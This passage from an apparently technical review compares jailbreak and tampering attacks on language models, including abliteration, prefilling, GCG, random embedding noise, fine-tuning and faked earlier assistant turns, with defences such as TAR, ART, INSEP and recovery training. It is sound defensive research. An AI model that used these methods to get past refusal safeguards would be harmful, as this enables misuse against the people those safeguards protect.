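Validation data here means a separate set of requests that the attacker uses to compare configurations and choose the best ones. The difference between 4% and 58% shows that a few configurations succeed much more often than the rest. If the average configuration succeeds on 4% of requests, at most about seven of the 96 can succeed on 58%. An attacker who finds one of them can edit the model once and use the edited model for every request.

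Trying a few more configurations can make an attack much more successful. On HarmBench, the configuration that performed best in validation succeeded against SEAM on only 8% of requests, but the best five together succeeded on 90%. A developer who tested only one configuration could wrongly conclude that the defence worked.

The paper gives two sets of results for the full search against TAR. In the main comparison, abliteration succeeds on 62% of AdvBench requests and 33% of HarmBench requests. In the budget analysis, it succeeds on 68% and 77%, although the paper describes the search as the same. The BeaverTails figure is 26% in both places, and all three SEAM figures match. Kuo and colleagues don't explain why the AdvBench and HarmBench figures differ.

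The two sets of HarmBench figures are inconsistent. The budget analysis gives 52% for five random configurations, but the main comparison gives a lower figure for a search over all 96, which can't do worse than a search over five of them. Either the main comparison understates the attack or the two analyses used different models or scoring. TAR's apparent resistance on HarmBench is therefore unreliable, although both sets of figures show that abliteration raises TAR's rate of harmful answers.

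### Resisting retraining without removing knowledge

TAR and SEAM address an attacker who fine-tunes the model. But a chat model has usually learned a good deal of harmful material before its refusal training begins, so the attacker may not need to teach it anything, only stop it from refusing. Making fine-tuning harder or more damaging blocks one way to do that, but abliteration and prefilling don't require fine-tuning.

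The prefill was identical for every request, and the abliteration was based on requests without answers, so the specifics in a harmful answer must have come almost entirely from the model. The results establish that the model still produces such material, but the judge didn't check whether it was accurate.

As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART estimates a refusal direction at every layer, then creates a copy of the model without the direction whose removal makes harmful answers most likely. It changes the original weights so that this abliterated copy is less likely to give harmful answers, while a separate term preserves safe responses. DeepRefusal and fail-closed training also teach models to refuse when part of the refusal mechanism is missing.

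According to the abstract, ART's gain is 10 to 20 percentage points. In tests on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, adding ART to SEAM cut abliteration's success rate on BeaverTails from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR cut the rate from 76% to 55%. ART alone cut the rate from 93% to 49%, a larger gain than the range in the abstract. It also cut the fixed prefill's success rate from 20% to 5%, but the model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%.

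A further test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared abliteration directly with harmful fine-tuning:

| Defence | Success of harmful fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

TAR protected better against fine-tuning, and ART protected better against abliteration. ART did not protect against fine-tuning at all, so the two kinds of robustness are at least partly separate. Combining the methods helped against both attacks, but each attack still succeeded on more than 40% of requests.

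TAR's 83.0% under abliteration is far above its 26% in the main BeaverTails comparison. The test that gave the higher figure used a different judge and a held-out set of BeaverTails requests. The undefended model's rate differed much less between the two, at 85% in the main comparison and 99% in this test. TAR's measured protection against abliteration therefore depends heavily on how researchers test it.

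Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require defences that remove harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal. Their experiments show why refusal alone is insufficient, but they did not test a model whose harmful knowledge had been successfully removed.

### Hiding the refusal direction

ART leaves the refusal direction easy to find and trains the model to stay safe without it. INSEP, by Brugere and colleagues, is instead meant to make the attacker's estimate of that direction inaccurate. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests produce overlapping activations along the direction that abliteration would remove.

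They measure the overlap by projecting each activation onto the estimated direction, which gives a single number $p = h \cdot \hat r$ per request. The separability is

$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

Suppose harmful requests average 5, harmless ones average 1, and each group has a variance of 1. The separability is $16/2 = 8$. If training moves the averages to 3.1 and 2.9 without changing the variances, the separability falls to 0.02. The difference between the averages then depends largely on which requests the attacker happened to choose, so removing it should have little effect on refusal.

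Training on this objective alone could destroy the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. INSEP therefore also trains the model to reproduce its own earlier refusals and its answers to harmless requests. At each step, it works on the requests that are still easiest to separate. A final term trains the model to refuse after an affirmative prefill.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the estimated direction ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 99.7% of the time before INSEP and 48.8% of the time after it, which is about chance. Another direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the model could still distinguish harmful requests. But removing that direction gave an average harm score of only 0.036, compared with 0.395 for the undefended model. The model's refusals no longer depended on a direction that was easy to estimate.

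Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on the eight models. The table includes ART and latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to stay safe while an adversary disturbs its activations. The figures are average harm scores from 0 to 1, not attack success rates.

| Attack | Undefended | ART | LAT | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one direction | 0.455 | 0.368 | 0.436 | 0.080 |
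| Removing several directions | 0.418 | 0.351 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Automated search for the best edit | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.506 | 0.081 |
| Prefilling | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.036 |

LAT nearly eliminated harmful answers after prefilling but gave little protection against abliteration, which removes one direction from the model. So a model can pass a prefill test and still be easy to abliterate. Some of LAT's low rates of harmful answers also came from refusing almost everything. The LAT-trained Llama-3.2-1B refused more than 85% of harmless requests.

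The ART results come from a reimplementation that trained only a small set of added weights, so they may understate how well the original method works. On 500 harmful requests, the ART version of Llama-3.2-1B often replied that it didn't understand and would be happy to help, instead of refusing. Manual checks of the disputed cases found 163 such evasions, which would count as successes for the defence if answers were scored only for harm.

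INSEP resists prefilling mainly because its training includes a term for that purpose. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score after prefilling was 0.101 for the undefended model, 0.062 for INSEP without the term and 0.022 with it. Training with the term but without the separability objective gave a score of 0.010. The term also helped against abliteration. After one direction was removed, the harm score was 0.052 with the term and 0.270 without it.

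The test prefills differed from the training prefills, but both sets were mostly generic openings and headings. Brugere and colleagues didn't use the wider range of strategies in the FAR.AI study. INSEP was also much weaker on Mistral-7B, where prefilling still gave a harm score of 0.231, down from 0.773.

INSEP also does not protect a model from harmful fine-tuning. After such fine-tuning, the defended version of Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.727. TAR shows the opposite pattern, partly resisting fine-tuning but resisting abliteration much less.

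INSEP normally protects the activations at the last token of the prompt, but an attacker can also look for the refusal direction at other tokens. When the attacker could estimate the direction at any of the last five tokens, the worst-case harm score on Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.328. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered the score to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps. Brugere and colleagues didn't test an attacker who optimises a new direction directly on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues' method could do. They say that INSEP makes attacks that estimate a direction harder, but don't claim that it stops every attacker.

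### Random changes to the input

An attack on the model's internal state can work without finding a refusal direction. Before the first layer, a model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, added random noise to the embeddings and let the model answer as usual, repeating this with new noise until it gave a harmful answer. They didn't change the prompt's text or the model's weights. The attacker has to supply embeddings instead of text, which an ordinary chat product doesn't allow.

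The researchers tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, and eventually obtained a harmful answer to every request from every model. Without noise, Llama-3.1-8B answered 8% of the requests when given 20 attempts at each. SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-7B answered 97% and 99% without noise, so their results provide almost no evidence about the attack.

The 100% success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. Twenty attempts per request were enough for five of the models, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B they succeeded on only 93 requests, and the hardest request took 160 attempts. Many attempts produced nonsense or text in another language, which an attacker would have to sort through. A language model labelled the answers, and the researchers read every one it had marked as unsafe.

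They defined success broadly, counting answers that supplied only part of what was requested. Some requests that worked only with noise, such as those for a personalised medical treatment plan or a program that recommends investments, were also less dangerous than the benchmark's name suggests.

Even with these reservations, the result is a problem for defences that rely on hiding the refusal direction, because an attacker can add random noise without estimating that direction. Training a model to tolerate disturbed activations, as LAT does, seems a more natural protection. But Dubey and colleagues tested only ordinary chat models, so their results don't show whether LAT, TAR, SEAM, ART or INSEP would resist the attack.

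## How do these attacks compare with jailbreaks written into the prompt?

Anyone who can send a message to a chatbot can try a jailbreak written into the prompt. Attacks on decoding, activations or weights require more control over the model, but an attacker who has that control usually needs less search to get a harmful answer.

### Access, cost and effort

Zhao and colleagues estimated how much computation several attacks need by counting passes through the model. A forward pass runs text through the model to produce its output. A backward pass calculates how small changes to the weights or the input would change that output, and attackers use it to fine-tune a model or to optimise a prompt automatically. The researchers counted writing a whole answer as one forward pass, and their totals are rough minimums for a successful attack. They did not include prefilling or changes to activations,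 so the table's entries for those attacks are estimates based on how the attacks work.

The last column applies only when a company hosts the model.

| Attack | Access needed | Forward / backward passes | Work for each new model | Effect on answer quality | Defences outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a person or a language model | Chat product or API | About 10 / 0 | Try existing prompts, then reword them | A disguise can pull the answer away from the real request | Filters, monitoring, account closure |
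| Prompt optimised with gradients | Weights for the search, then only text | About 1,000 / 100 | A new search, unless an old string still works | Probably small | Filters, monitoring, account closure |
| Prefilling | Some APIs, or the weights | 1 per attempt / 0 | Little for general openings, more for ones that imitate the model's reasoning | Small, unless the prefill replaces the reasoning | The same, and the provider can reject prefills |
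| Changed sampling settings | Some APIs, or the weights | About 10 / 0 | A search for settings that work | High temperatures can make text incoherent | The same, and the provider can fix the settings |
| Steering with a small unsafe model | The logits, at least in part | 1 / 0, plus the small models | A small unsafe model, ideally with the same vocabulary | More harmful than the small model's own answers | The same, and the provider can withhold logits |
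| Changed activations | Weights | 1 per example request, then 1 per answer / 0 | A new estimate of the refusal direction | Usually small for abliteration, larger for random noise | None, since hosted services don't offer this control |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | 1 / about 100 | A new training run | Small | Filters, monitoring, screening of training data |

On these figures, optimising prompts with gradients takes by far the most compute. Optimising a new string for each of 330 requests would take about 330,000 forward passes and 33,000 backward passes. Fine-tuning would take about 100 backward passes once, then 330 forward passes to answer the requests. An attacker who optimises prompts can use less compute by searching for one string that works on many requests.

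Counting steering as a single forward pass also leaves out some of the computation. Running two 7-billion-parameter models beside a 70-billion-parameter one adds about 20% to the computation for each answer. Zhao and colleagues reduced this to 3.7% by using smaller versions of the two models. Someone also has to fine-tune the unsafe model once beforehand.

The main work in prefilling is writing the openings. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker must tailor them to each request, which is difficult, and that large models may still refuse. The later FAR.AI study weakened the first objection, because it used another language model to write most of its prefills.

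### Optimised prompts and prefills exploit the same weakness

The best-known way to optimise a prompt automatically is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 together with AdvBench. GCG appends a string to a harmful request and repeatedly replaces tokens in that string, keeping replacements that make a chosen agreeing opening more likely. Backward passes indicate which replacements are worth trying. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the appended string and $o$ the opening, the search looks for

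$$\max_s \; P(o \mid x, s)$$

Prefilling supplies $o$ directly, so no search is necessary. The probability of a harmful answer with opening $o$ and continuation $h$ shows how the two attacks are related:

$$P(o, h \mid x, s) = P(o \mid x, s)\; P(h \mid x, s, o)$$

GCG raises the first factor on the right, and prefilling removes it. Suppose a harmful opening normally has a probability of 0.001, and its harmful continuation has a probability of 0.9 once the opening is in place. If an optimised string raises the opening's probability to 0.6 without changing the continuation's, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, compared with 0.9 if the attacker prefills the opening.

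Now suppose training reduces the probability of the continuation to 0.05. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.03 with the optimised string and 0.05 with the prefill. Teaching a model to recover from a harmful opening should therefore help against both attacks, and Qi and colleagues found that GCG succeeded less often after such training.

A prefill test takes little compute and gives an estimate of how much damage an optimised prompt could do. The estimate isn't a strict upper limit, because the optimised string stays in the prompt and may make the harmful continuation more likely, as well as the agreeing opening. An attacker can also optimise for something other than an agreeing opening.

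Prompt jailbreaks and prefill attacks differ in where an attacker can use them. A GCG search needs the model's gradients, but its result is ordinary text that anyone can paste into a chat product. An attacker can therefore run the search on an open-weight model and try the result on a closed one, though it may not work there. A prefill needs no search, but the attacker must control the start of the model's answer each time. On a service that allows this, adding a prefill to an existing prompt jailbreak often makes it considerably more effective.

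### Role play, disguise and persuasion

Many prompt jailbreaks change the request so that the model interprets it differently, rather than searching for an opening. Someone who wants burglary instructions might ask for a scene in a novel where a thief explains the work, hide the subject behind technical terms, or claim to be a locksmith.

A jailbreak prompt can succeed for several reasons. The model may not detect that the request is harmful. It may detect the risk but treat the stated purpose as a good reason to answer. Or the prompt may suppress refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful, which Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found in some jailbreaks.

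Only this last case closely resembles prefilling, which leaves the model's internal signal of harm strong, as Kwon found.

The difference affects which training helps. A model trained to stop partway through a harmful answer must still recognise that the answer is harmful. A disguised prompt may prevent this if the answer also looks harmless, for instance when the prompt requests innocuous pieces that the user will combine later. Training a model to recognise disguised harmful requests would do little against a prefill if the model had already recognised the harm and complied anyway.

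Prefill attacks are easier to score because they leave the request unchanged, so a judge only has to decide whether the answer fulfils it. When a prompt jailbreak rewrites the request, the judge must also decide whether the answer helps with the original one. For example, a model asked for a scene about a burglar might write one that contains no usable instructions. Some rewritten requests are also legitimate when other people make them. A locksmith may need to know how a lock fails, and a model that refused every such question would be over-refusing.

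The two approaches can overlap. Some of the most effective prefills in the FAR.AI study imitated a system message or cited an invented source, so they used persuasion inside the answer. An agreeing opening alone can't explain their success, because prefills that offered only generic agreement did much worse.

### Does resistance to one attack predict resistance to another?

A model's robustness to one attack may not predict its robustness to another. In tests of defences against changes to activations and weights, latent adversarial training, TAR and ART each protected a model much better against some attacks than against others. But these models were trained to resist particular attacks, and a broader set of models might show more consistent patterns.

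In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether testers could use tampering attacks, which change a model's activations or weights, to predict how the model would fare against prompt attacks they hadn't tried.

Testing with prompts can show only that a model is at least as unsafe as the worst answer found, since nobody can try every prompt. Che and colleagues compare their approach to structural engineering, where a building must withstand several times the load its designers expect. Similarly, a tester could apply an attack stronger than any prompt and use the result as a cautious estimate of how unsafe the model is.

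Tampering results could be useful for predicting which models are more vulnerable to prompt attacks, or for setting an upper limit on how often those attacks succeed. If tampering succeeded on 60% of requests for each of three models, while prompt attacks succeeded on 5%, 20% and 40%, the tampering results would give a correct upper limit but wouldn't show which models were more vulnerable to prompt attacks.

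Most of the experiments tested unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Che and colleagues used eight methods to suppress knowledge of potentially dangerous biology. They kept eight versions from each method and added one public model, for 65 in total. They then applied five prompt attacks, including GCG, and six tampering attacks. Each attack had to work across all questions, so it couldn't simply supply individual answers.

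The measure was accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. The table shows the unmodified model and the best version from four of the methods.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
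| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering restored most of the accuracy lost to representation rerouting, which suggests that the method had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Prompt attacks alone would have made the method look almost completely successful. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps, and a single step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A model is unlikely to relearn so much biology that quickly.

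The TAR model again resisted best, but its writing was often not fluent. It scored 0.12 on a test of conversation quality, compared with 0.78 for the unmodified model.

Kuo and colleagues propose that open-weight models will need defences that remove harmful knowledge, but none of the methods Che and colleagues tested did this reliably while preserving the model's usefulness.

Fine-tuning gave a good upper bound on how well prompt attacks worked. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. To make the test harder, the UK government's AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that most of the research team couldn't see, and fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

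Because of the five exceptions, this is a tendency, not a guarantee. The bound can also be very loose. For representation rerouting, the best tampering attack gave 66% accuracy, more than twice as much as any of the prompt attacks. If a company hosting a closed model used such a figure to estimate its risk from prompts, it would greatly overestimate the risk from the prompt attacks tested.

Milder kinds of tampering were better predictors of prompt attack results, which tended to correlate with the results of disturbing the activations, removing some of the weights or fine-tuning on harmless text. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the success of the worst prompt attack from the results of four others. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used only prompt attacks as predictors and 0.83 when they could also use tampering attacks.

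The correlations were weaker for the institute's hidden attack, though harmless fine-tuning and removing weights still predicted its success to some extent. Most of the 65 models are also successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they provide less evidence than 65 separately trained models would. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the results aren't independent.

There is less evidence on refusal. Che and colleagues ran similar tests on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. All eight were vulnerable to tampering, and fine-tuning again tended to beat prompt attacks. The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of the main prompt attacks, and Che and colleagues attribute this to having only nine models. It did correlate well with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack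 that spreads its prompts over several turns of conversation.

Three underlying patterns explained 96% of the variation in attack success across the nine models, compared with 89% for the unlearned models. Nine models can vary in at most eight independent ways, so a few patterns would explain much of the variation in any case. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the attacks exploit a few shared weaknesses.

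All the models also came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the attacks didn't include prefilling or logit manipulation. Fine-tuning can serve as a cautious check on a model's refusals, but there is little evidence that a good result against one kind of attack predicts a good result against the others. The reasons to expect prefill tests to predict GCG results are their shared mechanism and training experiments, not a comparison of this kind.

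### What hosted services allow

API providers differ in how much control they give customers beyond the prompt, and the available settings have changed quickly. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* still recommended prefilling to control format and keep Claude in character, although prefilling didn't work with extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode.

Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from many new models. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 launched without prefilling support in February, as did Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. According to the October notes, prefills could return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, also reject prefills, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

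The same documents show changes to other controls:

| Control | Earlier Claude models | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | Prefilling allowed, except with extended thinking | Prefills return an error |
| Temperature, top-p and top-k | Customers could change them | Developers should leave them out, and some values return an error |
| Forced tool call | Allowed | Returns an error |
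| Output that follows a schema | In testing from November 2025, general release in January 2026 | Available to most organisations |

A tool call is a structured request to another program, such as a search engine. Forcing the model to make a tool call limits how it can respond, much as a grammar does, so withdrawing the option to force one also removes a possible way around refusal.

Safety may not have been the reason for these changes. The release note for Opus 4.6 doesn't explain why prefilling ended. Claude's reasoning mode was already incompatible with prefilling in 2025, and customers can't turn that mode off on Fable 5.2, although the model determines when and how much to reason. The change may therefore partly reflect how the newer models work.

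The changes limit several decoding-side attacks. The API also never returns the full reasoning of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so harmful reasoning followed by a refusal is less useful to an attacker when it comes from these models than from an open-weight model.

Structured outputs remain as one form of control. They let a developer supply a schema, which describes the fields and data types an answer must contain. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the API enforces the schema through constrained decoding, the same basic method as a Python grammar. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes a similar option for the Claude models that Google hosts.

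A model can still refuse under a schema that includes a free-text field, but a Python grammar allows only code. Zhang, Lu and Li didn't test Claude in their grammar experiments, so their success rates don't show how Claude would respond to a restrictive schema. The experiments do show that other commercial APIs accepted a full grammar in 2026, including for GPT-5.

Anthropic also lets customers write the earlier messages in a conversation they send to Claude, including the assistant's. An attacker can use this to invent an earlier answer in which the model appears to have already complied. This is an input-side change, because the model still starts its new answer itself, so ending support for prefilling doesn't by itself prevent it.

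Anthropic's choices apply only to its own models. Struppek and colleagues reported in February 2026 that several providers supported prefilling through their APIs. Any company that hosts an open-weight model can decide which controls to offer, so the original developer can't restrict them.

### Closed services with filters

One view is that decoding-side attacks matter little for a closed service, because the provider can remove the controls these attacks require and filters can catch much of what gets through. Fable 5 has safety classifiers that check requests, as well as answers during generation. Checking the answer can detect harmful text whether a prefill, a grammar or an ordinary prompt caused it.

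The provider can also act against the customer. Since October 2026, businesses that resell access to Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which of their customers sent each request, so Anthropic can restrict one person without blocking the whole business. Someone running a downloaded model faces no such penalty for repeated attempts.

The model's own refusals still matter when a service uses a filter. Suppose a model complies with an attack 90% of the time and a filter misses 5% of harmful answers. Each attempt then has a 4.5% chance of success, and 20 independent attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. If the model complied only 5% of the time, the chance over 20 attempts would be about 5%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter may repeatedly catch or miss the same subject, and the provider may close the account before the twentieth try.

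Stricter filters can reduce the miss rate, but they also block more harmless text. In September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging customers for certain requests that its classifiers blocked before any output, but only in categories where it measured few false positives. These categories included biology but not cybersecurity, where legitimate and harmful requests can look very similar.

Some closed services also let customers fine-tune models, and Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could jailbreak GPT-3.5. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights and run it without the company's filters. Tampering tests are therefore relevant even to a developer that never intends to release its weights.

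### Open weights

The opposite view is that these attacks are the basic threat to an open-weight model, and that a prompt-only test leaves out most of the tools attackers have. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tools for testing how models withstand tampering, adds that efficient fine-tuning and abliteration have made such attacks increasingly accessible. It also notes that leading developers of closed models have warned that their systems may be crossing dangerous capability thresholds, with open models not far behind.

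Developers haven't always tested for tampering attacks. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reports on its pre-release safety tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention them, even though anyone would be able to change the models' weights.

It is less clear how much protection an open-weight model gains from resisting one of these attacks. An attacker can choose whichever method is easiest, so a model that resists prefilling but not abliteration may barely delay a skilled attacker, or even an unskilled one if someone has already published an abliterated copy. Resistance to prefilling helps more when the model also withstands changes to its weights, or when a hosting company keeps control of the weights but lets customers write the start of an answer.

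## Which training methods make refusal hold, and where do they fail?

A model with shallow safety alignment refuses reliably only when it writes the start of its response itself, so one remedy is to train it to refuse even after a response has begun harmfully. Researchers have tested this and several alternatives, mostly on chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters released before 2025. Their results show how the methods compare, but not how well current frontier models would resist attacks.

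### Training a model to recover from a harmful opening

A safety recovery example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. During training, the model receives the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, with the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

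Here $x'$ is an ordinary request and $y'$ is the original model's answer, which the second term preserves. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2. In half the cases $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and in the other half they drew $k$ uniformly from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal's tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening.

The resulting text is incoherent, since a set of instructions breaks off and a refusal follows without any transition.

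Lyu and colleagues' work on training gradients suggests why so few examples can have a large effect. When a model trains on an ordinary refusal, it learns mainly from the first few tokens. When it trains on a recovery example, it learns most at the point where the refusal interrupts the harmful text, and this point varies between examples.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
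| Prefilling 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

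The improvement against GCG and changed sampling settings is more informative than the prefilling result, because the training included neither attack. The prefilling test used openings of 5 to 40 tokens, and the model had practised on openings of up to 100. Harmful fine-tuning could still undo the model's refusals, although it often succeeded less than against the original model.

To preserve refusal during later fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues proposed a penalty that keeps the first five tokens of a response close to the original model's. When training data taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to see itself as an absolutely obedient assistant, the penalty cut the attack success rate from 79.5% to 8.1%. Even fine-tuning the same model on a harmless task, summarising conversations, raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost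 as well. The penalty could protect a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model. It offers no protection once someone holds the weights, because that person chooses the training objective.

### Harmless answers in place of refusals

A model that has learned to recover still needs refusal words to do so, and an attacker can make those words less likely. Rachidy and colleagues tested an attack that forces an agreeing opening and then lowers the scores of refusal words throughout the answer. Recovery training reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 92.6% to 59.4%, a much smaller reduction than against prefilling alone.

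Strategic deflection trains the model to prefer a harmless answer on a related subject. In one example, the model answered a request for a fake news story about a political candidate with advice on checking whether a news story is true. Such an answer can begin with an agreeing phrase and continue without the words that the attack suppresses. The attack makes refusals unlikely but doesn't make harmful text more likely than harmless text.

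| Model | Original | Recovery training | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.3% | Not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 94.7% | Not tested | 13.1% |

The training data came from 100 harmful requests. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a harmless question on the same topic, and a Mistral model answered both, starting from each of 34 agreeing phrases. This produced 3,400 pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers begin with the same phrase.

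The identical openings matter because of how the loss works. Rachidy and colleagues used Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a relative of DPO that needs no frozen reference model. Its preference term depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$. If both consist of an opening $o$ followed by a safe continuation $s$ or a harmful one $h$, then

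$$\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x, o) - \log \pi_\theta(h \mid x, o)$$

The opening's probability cancels out of this term, so training can reduce the term only by changing what follows the opening. This rules out the shortcut behind shallow alignment, which is to change only the opening.

The training objective matters as well as the data. When Rachidy and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same pairs with DPO, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% after CPO. They don't establish why, but one likely reason is that CPO has a second term that directly raises the probability of the harmless answer, while DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers. DPO can widen that gap by making the harmful answer less likely, even if the harmless one remains unlikely.

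Without an attack, the trained models usually still refused. Llama-2-7B-Chat used explicit refusal language in 98.0% of its answers to harmful requests, down from 99.6% before the training. The rate for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 95.8% to 85.6%, although the judge found none of its answers harmful.

Rachidy and colleagues tested only this attack and plain harmful requests. They did not try an adaptive attack, such as steering with a small unsafe model, which favours harmful content instead of penalising refusals. Nothing in the results suggests that deflection would withstand such steering.

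They also didn't test for over-refusal. Scores on four short benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but none of them contains harmless requests that look harmful. A model that deflected too readily could answer a different question from the one the user asked, which some users might not notice as easily as an open refusal.

### Treating refusal and harmful text as separate objectives

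The weakness of DPO is the starting point for Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. Let $r_s$ be the factor by which training has changed the safe answer's probability relative to the frozen reference model, and $r_h$ the same factor for the harmful answer. The strength of DPO's push on both answers is proportional to

$$\frac{r_h^{\beta}}{r_s^{\beta} + r_h^{\beta}}$$

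The weight DPO gives each example's gradient is 0.5 at the start of training. If the safe answer becomes ten times as likely and the harmful answer a tenth as likely, that weight falls to about 0.09 with $\beta = 0.5$, the value these researchers used. A refusal that started with a probability of 0.001 after some harmful opening would have reached only 0.01 by the time DPO had lost most of this weight.

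Their method, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), therefore gives each answer its own term:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x, y^h_{<k}) \;+\; \frac{2}{\beta} \log\big(1 + r_h^{\beta}\big)$$

The first term is recovery training, and its effect doesn't weaken just because the harmful answer $y^h$ has become unlikely. The second term lowers the probability of $y^h$, and its effect fades as that probability falls, which prevents the damage that training against the answer indefinitely would do to the model. To get enough harmful answers, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests and generated them with that copy.

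A weighted version, W-DOOR, concentrates on the tokens that turn an answer towards refusal, such as "cannot". It multiplies the loss on each token of the safe answer by

$$\big(p^{\text{safe}}_t \,/\, p^{\text{ref}}_t\big)^{1/\tau}$$

where $p^{\text{safe}}_t$ is the token's probability under a model that has already had safety training, and $p^{\text{ref}}_t$ is its probability under the reference model. With $\tau = 5$, a token that the safer model considers 32 times as likely as the reference model does gets a weight of 2, and a token with equal probability under both gets a weight of 1.

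These are the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. AutoDAN automatically searches for readable jailbreak prompts. The multi-turn attack begins with harmless questions and works towards the harmful request.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Recovery examples only | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
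| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

Recovery examples account for most of the improvement under prefilling, and the additional term matters more against GCG and AutoDAN. None of the methods helps much against the multi-turn attack. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the training contained no multi-turn or long-context conversations. In a long conversation, the model may also never reach a point that resembles the interrupted harmful answers it was trained on.

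The paper describes the success rate of prefilling attacks as a reliable measure of general robustness. Its own variants of the method rank in roughly the same order on most attacks. But the claim fails for another model in the comparison, a version of Llama-3-8B with representation rerouting, which disrupts the activations associated with harmful text. Prefilling succeeded against this model 33.8% of the time, far more often than against the models with recovery training. Yet the model resisted every other attack best, with success rates of 4.5% for GCG, 0% for AutoDAN and 21.3% for the multi-turn attack. Prefilling may work well for comparing versions of one method but poorly for comparing different methods.

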